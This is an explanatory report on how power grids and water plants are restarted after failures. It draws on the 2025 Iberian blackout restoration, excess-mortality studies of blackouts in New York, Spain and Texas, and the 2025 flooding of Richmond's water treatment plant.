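ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), based on the panel's factual report of October 2025, describes how the two countries restored power. Spain began with power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running, and added black starts. Portugal's only neighbour was Spain, which had also lost power, so Portugal began with black starts and later got help from Spain.

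The times below are in Spanish local time, one hour ahead of Portugal. Most come from the chronology in ENTSO-E (2025). The last time comes from Red Eléctrica, and the number of islands comes from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

| Time | After the collapse | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | First high-voltage line from France live again |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | Link from Morocco live again |
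| By about 13:30 | 1 hour | Several Spanish hydro plants begin black starts |
| 15:30 | 3 hours | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 16:11 | 3 h 38 min | One Portuguese black-start plant running |
| 17:26 | 4 h 53 min | The other Portuguese plant running |
| 18:36 | 6 h 3 min | First line from Spain to Portugal live again |
| 21:35 | 9 h 2 min | Southern high-voltage line to Portugal live again |
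| 00:22 | 11 h 49 min | Portuguese transmission grid restored |
| 04:00 | 15 h 27 min | Spanish transmission grid restored |
| 07:00 | 18 h 27 min | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored |

The only two Portuguese plants under contract to restart the grid from nothing had both failed to start in earlier attempts. The Portuguese woman's ventilator battery ran out at about the time the second plant started. If neither had started, Portugal would have waited for Spain until at least 18:36, and probably longer, because it would have had no powered sections of its own grid to connect.

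Attempts to build islands also failed in several regions of Spain, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to energise those areas from neighbouring ones. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reports that crews had to rebuild some islands. The restoration still succeeded because Spain was building several islands at once and had support from France. A plan that relies on one plant and one route is therefore weak, even if the plant has passed its tests.

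The panel found four main causes of delay. Black-start units were hard to start, and uncontrollable solar output destabilized the islands. Operators could see too little of what small generators were doing. Voice communications failed at power plants and local network companies, though the national grid operators' systems kept working.

A shortage of imported power does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Morocco supplied 900 MW and France up to 2,000 MW, according to Linnert and colleagues. In The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, Damian Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, says that doubling the cross-border links would not have sped up the recovery. This fits the record fairly well, since gas plants went from about 5,000 MW before the blackout to about 12,000 MW during the restoration. Most of the power therefore came from inside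 the country, and operators could only reconnect customers as fast as the islands could take on load.

Many homes can still be without power after the transmission grid is live again. At about 23:00, about 70% of Spain's transmission substations were live, but only about half of the country's demand had been restored. At the same hour, REN's *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025) reported that 85 of Portugal's 89 substations were live and about 2.5 million of its more than six million customers were connected. The time when the last substation comes back is therefore too early an estimate of when people relying on batteries will have power again.

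Even so, the restoration went well. Rouco Rodríguez (2025), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, notes that the Spanish peninsular grid had never had a total blackout before, so its operators had only practised restoring it from one. The day was mild and sunny, with no storm damage and no continuing attack.

The panel recommends realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years. Digital Substation adds that tests should also follow any significant change to a plant's voltage regulators or protection. European law already required a black-start test every three years, so the call for realism is probably the more important part of the recommendation. Starting on request on a quiet morning doesn't show that a unit can energise a long line or supply a block of houses. The panel wants tests with different generator settings and particular loads, such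 as pumps at hydro plants. It also recommends joint exercises for grid operators, local networks and power plants at least every three years, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't rely on public networks.

These recommendations are voluntary, as Power Magazine points out, but Portugal has at least acted on its shortage of black-start plants. Its regulator ordered REN to contract two more, the Baixo Sabor and Alqueva hydro stations, from 1 January 2026, according to a Lusa report carried by AMAN.

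### Restarting without SCADA

In Spain and Portugal, the control rooms could still command their grids. The FERC study examined what would happen if a blackout coincided with the loss of both SCADA and the *energy management system*, the software that uses SCADA's measurements to work out the state of the whole grid.

The study team concluded that all eight utilities could still carry out their restoration plans without SCADA, but that it would take longer and need many more people. Black-start units don't need SCADA to start, plant operators can read and control the frequency from their own panels, and staff can join islands by hand at the substation. One utility didn't use SCADA for its restoration steps anyway.

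Without SCADA, crews drive to substations, read the voltage meters, phone in the readings and operate the breakers as instructed. Some utilities assign control-room staff called "pinners" to mark the state of each line with coloured pins on a paper diagram. Others track each island's spare capacity on a spreadsheet. Reconnecting each block of load requires a round of calls between the control room, the substation and the power plant.

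The study also describes practical problems that could make this go wrong. Crews may get stuck in traffic because the signals are out, so one utility has arranged for helicopters. Most substations have no food, water or toilet for a person on a 12-hour shift. Utilities may not have enough regular substation staff, so some have had to train line workers and construction staff to read the meters.

The later stages are harder because, once the islands are large, operators normally rely on software that estimates the state of the grid and checks what would happen if another line failed. That software needs live measurements, and so would an AI system doing the same job. Engineers can type in readings from the field and run an offline model, but the results may be hours old. Some utilities said they might leave their islands separate until SCADA came back, so that one mistake would not black out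 everything again. Customers would have power in the meantime, though with less backup if a generator failed.

The study makes a good case that nothing in the physics or the equipment rules out a manual restart, but it is weaker evidence that the average utility could manage one today. The eight utilities volunteered, and the team picked them partly for their reputation for competence and their experience of real emergencies. The evidence came from documents, discussions and site visits, not from a test restart with SCADA switched off. A few of the utilities had begun exercises for this case, but most had never included it in their restoration training. Spain and Portugal also had plans and contracted plants, and several black starts still failed. Whether a utility could restart manually also depends on whether it has kept the crews and their skills.

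### Ukraine, December 2015

FERC's team cited the December 2015 outage in Ukraine as one reason for the study. Intruders had opened breakers at three regional distribution companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers, and disabled much of the companies' remote control. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Remote control took far longer to repair, and crews were still operating some breakers by hand months later.

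Takeover thus took a few hours and restoration took months, and customers mostly noticed only the takeover. This worked because the companies could still fall back on people.

But Ukraine's national transmission grid stayed energized throughout, so the crews switching manually could reconnect to a steady supply without having to start a plant, hold a frequency or join islands. Spain and Portugal did need a black start, but their control rooms were working. The scenario in the FERC study combines manual switching with a black start, which would presumably be harder than either recovery.

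### How fast a restart has to be

Great Britain is unusual in setting a time limit for restoring power. Under its Electricity System Restoration Standard, by 31 December 2026 the system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. The main North American standard requires restoration plans, training and a test of each black-start unit at least every three years, but sets no time limit for restoring power to customers.

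European Union rules require substations that are essential to a restoration plan to work for at least 24 hours without outside power. The batteries in the FERC study typically last eight hours. Twenty-four hours would have covered the whole restoration in Spain.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, puts the last reconnections at around 17 hours, a little earlier than Red Eléctrica's figure. The restoration could have taken several times as long and still met the British targets. Such targets are based on what a grid can do, and somebody else has to account for customers' buffer time. A hospital planning for the British standard would need fuel for up to five days, and a patient at home with a four-hour battery would need another source of power on the first afternoon.

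## How many people die when the electricity stops, and of what?

Officials and the press in Spain and Portugal linked about eight deaths to the blackout of 28 April 2025. Two later studies estimate that 150 to 170 more people than expected died in Spain over three days. The figures are compatible because the second is a statistical estimate that also includes deaths nobody attributed to the blackout.

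### Lists and estimates

*Excess mortality* is the number of people who died in a period minus the number a model expects would have died without the event:

Excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

The model estimates expected deaths from other years, usually adjusting for the season and long-term trends. This estimate is uncertain, so the number of excess deaths needs an interval. For example, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,630 deaths in Spain from 28 to 30 April 2025, when the model predicted 3,483, with a 95% interval from 3,300 to 3,665. The difference is 147 excess deaths, with an interval from −35 to 330. The extra deaths could be chance, because the interval includes zero.

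Which deaths are attributed to a blackout or storm depends on what the person certifying each death knows. Eula Piangenti, aged 89, needed oxygen at home in Galveston County, Texas. In the blackout of February 2021 her supply stopped for about 18 hours, and she died shortly after the power came back. Her recorded cause of death was heart failure. The county's chief medical examiner changed it to exposure in the storm after a reporter asked about the case, according to BuzzFeed News (2021). Lists can also include too many people. The Louisiana Department of Health (2026) removed a 62-year-old man from its list of winter-storm deaths after further investigation.

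Excess mortality doesn't depend on the causes recorded on death certificates, but it can't identify individual victims. It is also a net figure, so it includes deaths from anything unusual about those days, such as severe cold, minus any deaths that the event prevented.

### New York, August 2003

The power failed in New York City shortly after four on a hot afternoon, and the whole city had it back by the following evening. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) modelled deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, the day of the week, the season and long-term trends. A separate term for the blackout days measured how far deaths on those days departed from the usual pattern.

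Accidental deaths rose by 122% during the blackout (95% interval 28 to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12 to 41%), for a total of about 90 excess deaths. Fox News reported that the city's health department had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide.

Accidental deaths rose by the larger percentage, but the city would normally have had only about ten over those days, so they made up just 12 of the 90 excess deaths. The other 78 were from disease, a 25% rise over the roughly 310 expected. Of those 78, 38 were from heart and circulatory conditions, three from respiratory problems and 37 from other illnesses.

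Some people who die in a blackout might have died within days anyway. Epidemiologists call this *mortality displacement*, and one sign is a dip in deaths soon afterward. Anderson and Bell found no dip. The risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, which suggests most victims had not been about to die.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

García-García and colleagues used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system, which collects death notifications from 4,128 civil registries. On the day of the blackout, 20 fewer people died than the model predicted. Over the next two days, 84 and then 83 more people died than predicted, an excess of about 7% each day.

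To see how unusual this was, the team calculated the same three-day total for every day from mid-April to 11 May in 2025 and five earlier years. The blackout total ranked twelfth out of 162. Excesses of that size therefore also occur in Spain without a blackout, and the team doesn't claim that the blackout caused this one.

The excess looks clearer at ages 65 to 84, with 94 extra deaths, but the published interval of 63 to 125 is much too narrow. Even if the model's expectation of 1,359 deaths were exactly right, chance alone would give a three-day count a 95% range of about 72 either way (1.96 × √1,359). An excess of 94 would still fall outside that range.

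Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, studied Spain and Portugal. *Nature Communications* published the study in July 2026, with the same main estimate as the earlier preprint. They built three Bayesian models of daily deaths by age, sex and region, allowing for temperature and public holidays. They used data from 2010 onwards but left out the weeks with many COVID-19 deaths. They tested each model by predicting deaths in the weeks of early 2025 in turn, then used the best one to predict deaths in the week of the blackout.

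| Period | Excess deaths in Spain (95% interval) | Excess deaths in Portugal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April only | 14 (−59 to 80) | −32 (−71 to 4) |
| 28 to 30 April | 167 (28 to 300) | 6 (−65 to 73) |
| 28 April to 4 May | 72 (−202 to 319) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

The three-day estimate of 167 is close to García-García and colleagues' 147, and this time the interval excludes zero. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both teams analysed largely the same Spanish death records. The teams also disagree about who died, with Konstantinoudis and Riou finding most of the excess among women aged 85 and over rather than people aged 65 to 84. They report the 167 deaths as a 2.4% increase, but on about 3,480 expected deaths it would be 4.8%.

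The smaller excess over the whole week could mean that very frail people died a few days early. It could also be noise, since the interval runs from 202 fewer deaths to 319 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou say that some of the deaths attributed to the days after the blackout may have happened on 28 April and been recorded late. The blackout also interrupted death notifications for a few days, though García-García and colleagues say that this didn't affect the final counts.

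In Portugal, neither the three-day nor the weekly figure shows a clear excess of deaths, but the three-day interval is consistent with several dozen extra deaths. Excess mortality is too imprecise to show that a short blackout killed nobody. In Spain, for example, 50 extra deaths over three days could not be distinguished from normal variation.

When deaths are few, individual reports are more informative. Konstantinoudis and Riou give seven reported deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, while García-García and colleagues cite a press count of ten. Four of the eight died from carbon monoxide or fire, which typically result from running generators indoors or leaving candles unattended. Three of those four were presumably the Galician family whose generator the authorities were investigating. The person who died in Portugal was the woman whose ventilator battery ran out.

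### Texas, February 2021

Temperatures in large parts of Texas fell below −12°C, and grid operators cut off customers because power stations couldn't meet demand. More than two-thirds of Texans lost power that week, for an average of 42 hours, according to a University of Houston study cited by BuzzFeed News. The cuts saved the grid from collapse but left people in unheated homes, some for up to five days.

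The state health department, Texas DSHS (2021), put the death toll at 246. Its staff searched death certificates for mentions of the storm, followed up likely causes such as hypothermia, and counted a death only if a medical certifier confirmed the connection. FOX 4's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm* gives the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hypothermia and frostbite | 161 |
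| Existing illness made worse, for example by lost dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fires and burns | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

Some of these people, such as those who crashed on icy roads, would probably have died even with the power on. But the list leaves many people out. BuzzFeed News trained a model on weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, applied it to 2021 and subtracted the deaths from COVID-19. This gave an estimate of 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February alone, with a range from 426 to 978. Deaths from heart disease rose by more than 200 that week.

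Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised BuzzFeed News, later estimated 814 deaths, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). Karlinsky called that number "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022). The two estimates use similar methods, so they are not really independent.

The official list of storm deaths was short partly because only about a dozen of the 254 counties in Texas have a medical examiner. Elsewhere, elected officials who need no medical training decide the cause of death. Even a medical examiner may not know that the heating was off. One told BuzzFeed News that his office would have counted two deaths as storm-related if it had known what the families later told reporters.

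The ratio of estimated to reported deaths varies too much for anyone to work out a blackout's toll by multiplying the reported deaths by a standard factor. The New York estimate is 15 times the official count, and the Spanish estimates are more than 20 times the seven reported deaths. In Texas the ratio is about three, probably because deaths from hypothermia are easier to attribute to the storm than deaths from heart attacks.

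### Was it the cold or the power cut?

Neighbouring states had the same storm without such long power cuts, and BuzzFeed News found no similar spike in deaths there. Karlinsky takes this as evidence that most of the Texas deaths came from the outage. It is decent evidence, although the neighbours have far fewer people, so a proportionate spike would have been harder to see. But the outage and the cold also worked together, because the outage shut off heating and losing heating kills people only when it is cold outside. The Iberian blackout cut power to more people, but it came on a mild day and its estimated toll was much smaller.

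Comparing nursing homes hit by the same storm is another way to separate the effects of losing power or water from those of the storm itself. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-stay residents of 1,174 Texas homes. Deaths fell across the homes as COVID-19 vaccination spread, but they fell less in those that had lost power or water. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23), or about ten extra deaths a week among some 8,000 residents.

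Downer and colleagues found no significant difference for homes that lost only power, but a much larger difference of 0.60 points (0.04 to 1.16) for homes that lost both power and water. The study compared the second to fifth weeks after the storm with the weeks before it. It left out the storm week, so it would have missed anyone who died while the power was off.

After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, power loss alone seemed to increase deaths among nursing home residents. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) found that residents of homes that lost power had 24% higher odds (5 to 47%) of dying within seven days than residents of homes that kept it. The hurricane may also have hit the homes that lost power harder.

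Some outages have no obvious effect on deaths. In *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, Yamasaki and colleagues (2024) report little effect in the Tokyo area, although Konstantinoudis and Riou cite the same study for an 11% rise.

### Who dies

People who depend on medical equipment at home are the most obvious victims. More than 3% of older Americans use such equipment, according to *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of New York City households include somebody who does, and that the share is nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods with more of these households tend to be poorer, which makes a spare battery harder to afford.

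When such equipment stops, a death can be clearly linked to the power cut. The Louisiana Department of Health's *LDH confirms five additional winter storm-related deaths* reports a coroner's finding that a 79-year-old woman died from lack of oxygen after her electric oxygen concentrator failed in an outage. Deaths of this kind are a minority of those recorded. In Texas, they are included in the 25 deaths from worsened illness, which make up about a tenth of the official total. The true share is probably higher because a death recorded as a heart attack may have begun with a failed machine, as Karlinsky points out.

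Power cuts can also stop treatment outside the home. Julius Gonzales, aged 80, drove to a dialysis appointment in Texas on 15 February 2021 and found the clinic closed because it had no power. He went back to a mobile home that he and his wife couldn't get warm, and died early the next morning. His death certificate listed cardiovascular disease and didn't mention the storm. His widow thinks the cold made his heart give out. Missing dialysis may also have contributed, and no statistical study could determine whether that or the cold mattered more.

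Most of the excess deaths in New York were from ordinary diseases, especially heart disease. Many residents of tall buildings had no lift or running water and may have had to carry water up the stairs. Pharmacies closed, ambulances took longer, and some people sat in dark subway trains with no idea what had happened. These are plausible explanations, but Anderson and Bell's data don't show which of them caused deaths.

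Older people are at the highest risk, though the studies disagree about which ages suffer most. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports that people aged 65 to 74 suffered most in New York, a younger group than either of those in the Spanish studies. But about two-fifths of the people on the official Texas list of deaths were under 60.

Carbon monoxide can kill healthy people of any age when they improvise heat or power during an outage. Texans ran generators, grills and cars in enclosed spaces to keep warm. A working alarm or a generator kept outdoors can prevent these deaths even if the power stays off.

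### Would a faster restoration have saved them?

Nobody yet knows how many of these people would have lived if the power had come back sooner, because that would require knowing how long each of them had been without it. In Spain, power returned at different times even within a single municipality, and García-García and colleagues say there is no official record of those times. The Texas nursing homes also didn't report how long their outages lasted.

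Most of the measured excess deaths in Spain fell on 29 and 30 April, when nearly everybody had power again. The length of the blackout could still have mattered. Somebody who had a heart attack on the stairs on Monday might have died on Wednesday, and an earlier restart might have spared them the climb.

Buffer time gives a rough idea of who could benefit from faster restoration. Restoring power in 10 hours instead of 16 helps people who can manage for 12 hours, but not someone whose ventilator battery lasts four. In Texas, where many people spent more than a day in the cold, restoring heat a day earlier would very likely have saved lives.

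## Can a water treatment plant be stopped, or run by hand, without harm?

A water treatment plant can usually stop for several hours without harming anyone, because tanks and reservoirs hold treated water between the plant and its customers. People can also do much of its computers' work by hand. But the stored water runs out, and if the wrong part stops first, the plant can be wrecked within minutes, as happened in Richmond, Virginia, in January 2025.

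### From river to tap

Richmond's plant treats river water much as other large plants do. It can produce 132 million US gallons (500 million litres) a day and typically produces 50 to 75 million gallons, according to the *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), an investigation for the state by the engineering firm SEH.

Treatment starts with coagulation. River water carries clay and microbes too fine to settle, so the plant mixes in a chemical such as alum that makes them stick together. Gentle stirring builds them into clumps, most of which sink in settling basins. The right dose depends on the flow and on how dirty the river is. A controller normally adjusts the dose using a flow meter, but Richmond's operators said their meters could differ from other measurements by up to 50%, so they adjusted some doses by hand. Idaho's rules, which Justia reproduces, require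 coagulation whenever a plant of this type is running. If the dosing fails and nobody can do it by hand, the plant has to stop.

Next, gravity pulls the water down through beds of sand, which filter out most of the remaining particles. This filtering needs no electricity. When the filters clog, operators *backwash* them by pumping water up through the sand and sending the dirty water to waste. Instruments track the turbidity, or cloudiness, of the filtered water, because a rise suggests that particles, and perhaps parasites, are getting through.

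Filtered water collects in a tank called a clearwell. Richmond's two clearwells are small and lie under the filter buildings, so pumps have to empty them as fast as the filters fill them. The pumps send the water to basins where a disinfectant kills most of the remaining microbes. Engineers measure the disinfection by its CT:

CT = C × T

C is the concentration of disinfectant in milligrams per litre, and T is the contact time in minutes. The required CT depends on the microbe, the disinfectant and the temperature. It is higher in cold water, and far higher for chloramine, which Richmond uses, than for chlorine.

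Suppose a plant that uses chlorine produces 200 million litres a day, and its contact basin holds 8 million. On average, water spends 8 / 200 of a day in the basin, or 58 minutes. Some of it passes through faster, so engineers use the time by which the first tenth has left, say 40 minutes. With 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the CT (concentration multiplied by contact time) is 1.5 × 40 = 60. If demand rises by half, the contact time drops to 27 minutes and the CT to 40, so the plant has to raise the chlorine to about 2.25 milligrams per litre to restore the CT to 60. If the chlorine feed fails at the original flow, a tenth of the untreated water will have reached the outlet within 40 minutes. An operator or an automatic control has to detect the failure and stop the flow before then.

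More pumps then lift the water to reservoirs and tanks around the city.

Richmond's operators ran much of this process themselves, typing pump speeds into SCADA, watching the flows and tank levels, and correcting the speeds. Similar plants leave that job to a control program. Filling a filtered-water pump with water so that it could start took two people, one at SCADA and one in the pump room. The plant normally had eight operators on the day shift and three at night. People can run a large plant without automatic adjustment, but these operators still relied on SCADA to see and command the equipment. State rules require a way to work essential equipment independently of SCADA, according to the Virginia Department of Health. Running a whole plant without SCADA takes people at the pumps and valves, a way for them to talk to each other, and hand tests of the water.

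### How long a stop stays safe

If operators doubt the quality of the water, the safe choice is to stop producing it. Bad water can reach thousands of homes before anyone warns the residents, but it harms nobody while it sits in a basin. The pause also gives the disinfectant longer to work. Some equipment can stop the flow automatically. For example, the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) specifies that the shutdown valves on an ultraviolet disinfection unit must be closed when the unit has no power.

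Stopping stays safe only while the stored water lasts:

Buffer in hours = 24 × usable volume / daily demand

A tank's usable volume excludes water too low to supply customers at adequate pressure. Richmond's Byrd Park Reservoir normally holds about three-quarters of the city's stored water. In January 2025, half of the reservoir was out of service for roof repairs, which removed about 34 million gallons, or nearly 14 hours of supply at a demand of 60 million gallons a day. The remaining storage lasted less than 12 hours. With the whole reservoir in use, the city would have had roughly a day of supply, about the minimum that SEH says utilities typically keep.

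If customers halve their water use, the stored water lasts twice as long. It can run out sooner if they fill their bathtubs when they hear that the plant has stopped.

### When the pressure goes

Water mains leak, and pressure normally makes the leaks run outwards. When the pressure falls, dirty groundwater or sewage can seep in, and water can siphon back from hoses and tanks. Virginia requires at least 20 pounds per square inch (1.4 bar) at every connection. Once the pressure drops too low, the utility has to refill the pipes, flush and disinfect them, and test the water before people can safely drink it unboiled. Restoring safe water therefore takes longer than restarting the plant.

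Fire hydrants draw on the same mains, so fire crews may have to bring water by tanker or pump it from a river. Dialysis clinics have trouble too, because a typical four-hour session uses about 120 litres of purified water. Hospitals need water for heating and toilets as well as for patients. VCU Medical Center, the largest hospital in the Richmond region, had no regular supply for seven days, according to Real Radio 804's summary of a Richmond Times-Dispatch report. Staff struggled to keep the heat on and carried buckets up in the lifts to flush toilets. The hospital cancelled elective procedures and asked ambulances to go elsewhere.

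A sewage works is harder to stop than a drinking water plant because it can't turn off its inflow, which continues as long as people flush toilets and rain runs into the drains. If the pumps fail, sewage fills the pipes and then overflows into streets, basements or a river. Storage delays the overflow, but for less time in wet weather. Vogelsong (2026) reports in *DPU* that Richmond has Virginia's largest combined sewer system, which carries sewage and rainwater in the same pipes, and has long struggled to fix it. A works that can't treat its inflow may have to release it untreated, which protects people's homes but exposes people downstream to the sewage.

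### Rules for plants with nobody in them

Some water plants run for much of the day with nobody on site. The Great Lakes board, whose members are regulators from ten US states and Ontario, has a policy statement on unattended plants that treat surface water, such as water from rivers and lakes. It sets these conditions, among others:

- The plant shuts itself down on every major alarm and cannot restart itself afterwards.
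- People can operate all the equipment and processes manually.
- A certified operator is always on standby, with remote control of the plant and close enough to reach it in a reasonable time. An operator also visits at least once a day.
- Stored water is sufficient to meet demand and CT requirements if the automation fails or the plant shuts down.
- Before the plant runs unattended, it completes a trial of at least six months with an operator on duty, including tests of every critical component.

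The ban on automatic restarts makes sense because the problem that set off the alarm may remain. The storage condition covers any failure of the automation, so it presumably also applies when an AI stops.

These conditions come from the 2012 edition, and the board has since issued at least one newer edition. The EPA's *Richmond Public Utilities Inspection Report* cites a 2018 edition, which has a provision on real-time monitoring of water quality. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* explains that the standards are a guide that each state adapts to its own laws.

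Wisconsin has turned much of this into law. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* allows remote operation only if an engineering analysis finds that the distribution system stores enough water "to allow response and resolution to problems". In effect, the stored water has to last until people can fix the fault. Plants that treat for acute contaminants also need manual override of everything, standby operators, daily visits, and alarms for faults that include power failure and flooding. Unlike the board's policy, this section of the code doesn't require the plant to shut down automatically.

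The Illinois General Assembly's *Automatic Equipment* allows water treatment plants to shut down automatically as long as people restart them. However, plants that treat only groundwater in processes not exposed to contamination may start automatically.

Neither Wisconsin nor the board says how many hours of storage are enough. A plant that usually recovers from faults in four hours might look safe with 12 hours of stored water, but it could run out if a fault took three days to repair.

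### How Richmond's plant flooded

Richmond's plant had people on site around the clock, and three operators were on duty the night it failed. It had two electricity feeds from different substations. For more than 20 years it had relied on just one in winter to save money, with an automatic switch called a bus tie to bring in the other if the first failed.

At about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, a winter storm knocked out the power feed in use. A second feed stayed live, but its power couldn't reach the plant because the bus tie, the switch meant to connect it, didn't switch over. Investigators later found a burnt-out coil and a blown fuse.

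The pumps stopped, but gravity kept carrying water through the filters into the clearwells. SEH estimates that a clearwell overflows in less than three minutes at normal flow. The clearwells had no overflow pipe, so the water spilled into basements full of pump motors and electrical controls.

The designers had planned for this by fitting each filter's outlet valve with an electric motor and providing backup batteries to close all 22 valves in a power cut. But the valves needed power to close (an energise-to-trip design), and they stayed open. SCADA began recording bad data from the valves in less than a minute, but they take more than a minute to close. SEH concludes that the batteries were past their useful life and failed almost at once.

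HNTB, the engineering firm the city hired, was less sure and left open whether weak batteries or a wider control-system fault was to blame, according to The Richmonder's *State will put Richmond water plant on corrective plan*. A brief loss of power at 4:25 that morning may also have partly drained the batteries, the utility's interim director said in WTVR's *Richmond's water plant had backup generators*. Battery age and the earlier power loss could both have contributed, since an old battery has little charge to spare. The state's case for worn-out batteries is fairly strong because the plant had no schedule for testing or replacing them, and battery-system failures in 2021 and 2022 had stopped production or flooded a basement.

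The same batteries powered the controllers that reported the valves' positions, so operators lost the readings that would have shown the valves were still open. The valves were also in the lowest part of the building. HNTB found that water reached 2 to 3 feet (60 to 90 centimetres) in some places in less than 12 minutes, according to The Richmonder's *Final water report released; city estimates the crisis will cost $5 million*. SEH's timeline puts the water 6 feet above the basement floor after ten minutes. On either account, nobody could have safely closed 22 valves by hand.

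The operators followed their emergency checklist, which told them to start portable pumps. About 42,000 gallons a minute were coming in, and the plant's two portable pumps could remove a total of about 3,500. HNTB also found that the pumps discharged the water near the intake, so it could flow back into the basement. Staff then started closing the 19 gates that let water into the filters. They had to do this by hand, and closing most of the gates took at least half an hour. The water already in the filters kept draining into the clearwells.

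### Could staff have saved it?

The plant had two backup generators, but only an electrician could start and connect them, and none was on site. The electrical supervisor on call arrived about 45 minutes after the power failed. He decided to find the fault in the bus tie first, because connecting the generators without knowing what was wrong might have damaged more equipment. He had the second feed connected by 7:05, but by then the water had ruined pumps and controls.

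The Virginia Department of Health lists the lack of an on-site electrician among the utility's critical errors, but the analysis by SEH, the state's contractor, suggests one would have helped less than that implies. SEH thinks an electrician in the maintenance office would have needed at least 15 minutes to reach the switchgear with tools and another 35 to fix it, which would have restored power at 6:35. Water was already rising on the pump-room floor at 6:20. SEH's argument is convincing given the staff and procedures the plant had. With a rehearsed procedure, an electrician waiting at the switchgear might have saved some of the pumps, but could hardly have prevented the overflow in three minutes.

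Staff could not take over quickly enough to be the plant's main protection, however skilled they were. The plant needed valves that closed automatically. The health department says that the utility relied too much on manual operation and calls the crisis "completely avoidable". This is consistent with SEH's view that nothing staff could have done that morning would have prevented it, because replacing the batteries earlier could have.

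The health department also says the crisis would never have happened if both feeds had been supplying the plant. SEH broadly agrees, but says part of the plant would still have lost power. The valves there would have depended on the same worn-out batteries.

### Getting the water back

The times below come from SEH.

| Time after the power failed | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 h 20 min | Power returns |
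| 2 h 35 min | Floodwater starts to fall |
| 10 h 41 min | City tells customers to boil their water |
| About 26 hours | Plant treats a limited amount of water |
| About 50 hours | Treated water starts reaching the main reservoir |
| About 66 hours | Full flow leaves the plant |
| About 75 hours | Minimum pressure returns across the city |
| About 5 days | City lifts the advice to boil water |

An 80-minute power cut stopped full production for nearly three days. Even with the whole reservoir in use, the city would have run short.

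Staff couldn't monitor the plant through SCADA for 18 hours, so they did much of the early recovery without it. Power had returned, but the network couldn't reconnect to the controllers until a contractor reset it. Workers pumped out the basements, dried motors and replaced valve parts. They treated the first water within about a day, which suggests that the staff were good at repairs even though they had been too slow to prevent the flood.

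Restarting the plant posed a problem much like a black start, because some of the filter valves in one half of the plant needed pressure from the city's own water mains to move. The mains had lost pressure, partly because an unattended pumping station with no SCADA connection had kept running until it emptied the chlorine contact basins. Staff had tried to restart that half first and had to switch to the other half, which had electric valves. On 7 January operators began backwashing filters without knowing that somebody had turned off the pumps that carry the dirty water away, and a basement flooded again. SEH estimates that each setback delayed the recovery by an hour or two, and thinks written procedures and practice would have sped it up.

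Chesterfield County, which buys water from Richmond, kept its pressure up with its own sources. Its staff saw pressure fluctuate in neighbouring systems and disconnected the county from the city's supply within minutes, the county's utilities director says in Richmond Magazine's *Untapped*. They used a procedure they practised regularly.

### Did anyone die?

The crisis affected about 230,000 Richmond residents, according to WSLS's *'Completely avoidable'* (2025), as well as people in neighbouring counties. The published accounts from the state and the city don't link any deaths to it. The head of VCU Health said no patients there suffered adverse outcomes. The mayor said in Virginia Business that other hospitals managed by bringing in water tankers. State agencies helped send tankers to healthcare facilities.

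This is decent evidence that the failure caused no obvious deaths, but a few less obvious ones could have gone unnoticed. At roughly the US average death rate, about 28 of the city's residents would die in any five days, and chance could move that number by about ten either way. An excess-mortality study would therefore probably miss a handful of extra deaths. The hospitals also had outside help that might not have been available if many water plants had failed at once.

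### What Richmond changed

The plant now uses both power feeds all year. If one fails, the plant automatically switches to the other, then to generators if that fails too, according to WTVR's *One year after water crisis, major culture shift at Richmond DPU*. The utility has also installed new batteries. HNTB recommended duplicate battery systems for the valves in each half of the plant, each able to run for at least an hour, and the City of Richmond's *After-action Tracker* (2025) marks that as done. By 30 June 2025 the city had marked 22 of HNTB's 30 recommendations as done, including written procedures and formal training. It was still working on the other eight, which included larger drainage pumps and switches for closing the valves from a safe place.

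The main equipment was still below ground a year after the flood. The mayor said in WTVR's *Richmond seeks $40M in upcoming state budget to prevent future water crises* that moving it would require redesigning the whole plant. Until the city moves it, a power cut can still flood the basements if the batteries and the backup power both fail, though that is now much less likely.

The state later issued another order against the city over a boil-water advisory on 27 and 28 May 2025. In September 2026 a regional working group recommended a $32.8 million state grant for better filters at the plant (Mirshahi, 2026, *Regional water workgroup recommends $32.8M for Richmond treatment plant upgrade*). The city aims to finish the filter work in 2027 (Phillips, 2026, *At regional water meeting, VDH lauds 'extraordinary' improvements at Richmond facility*).

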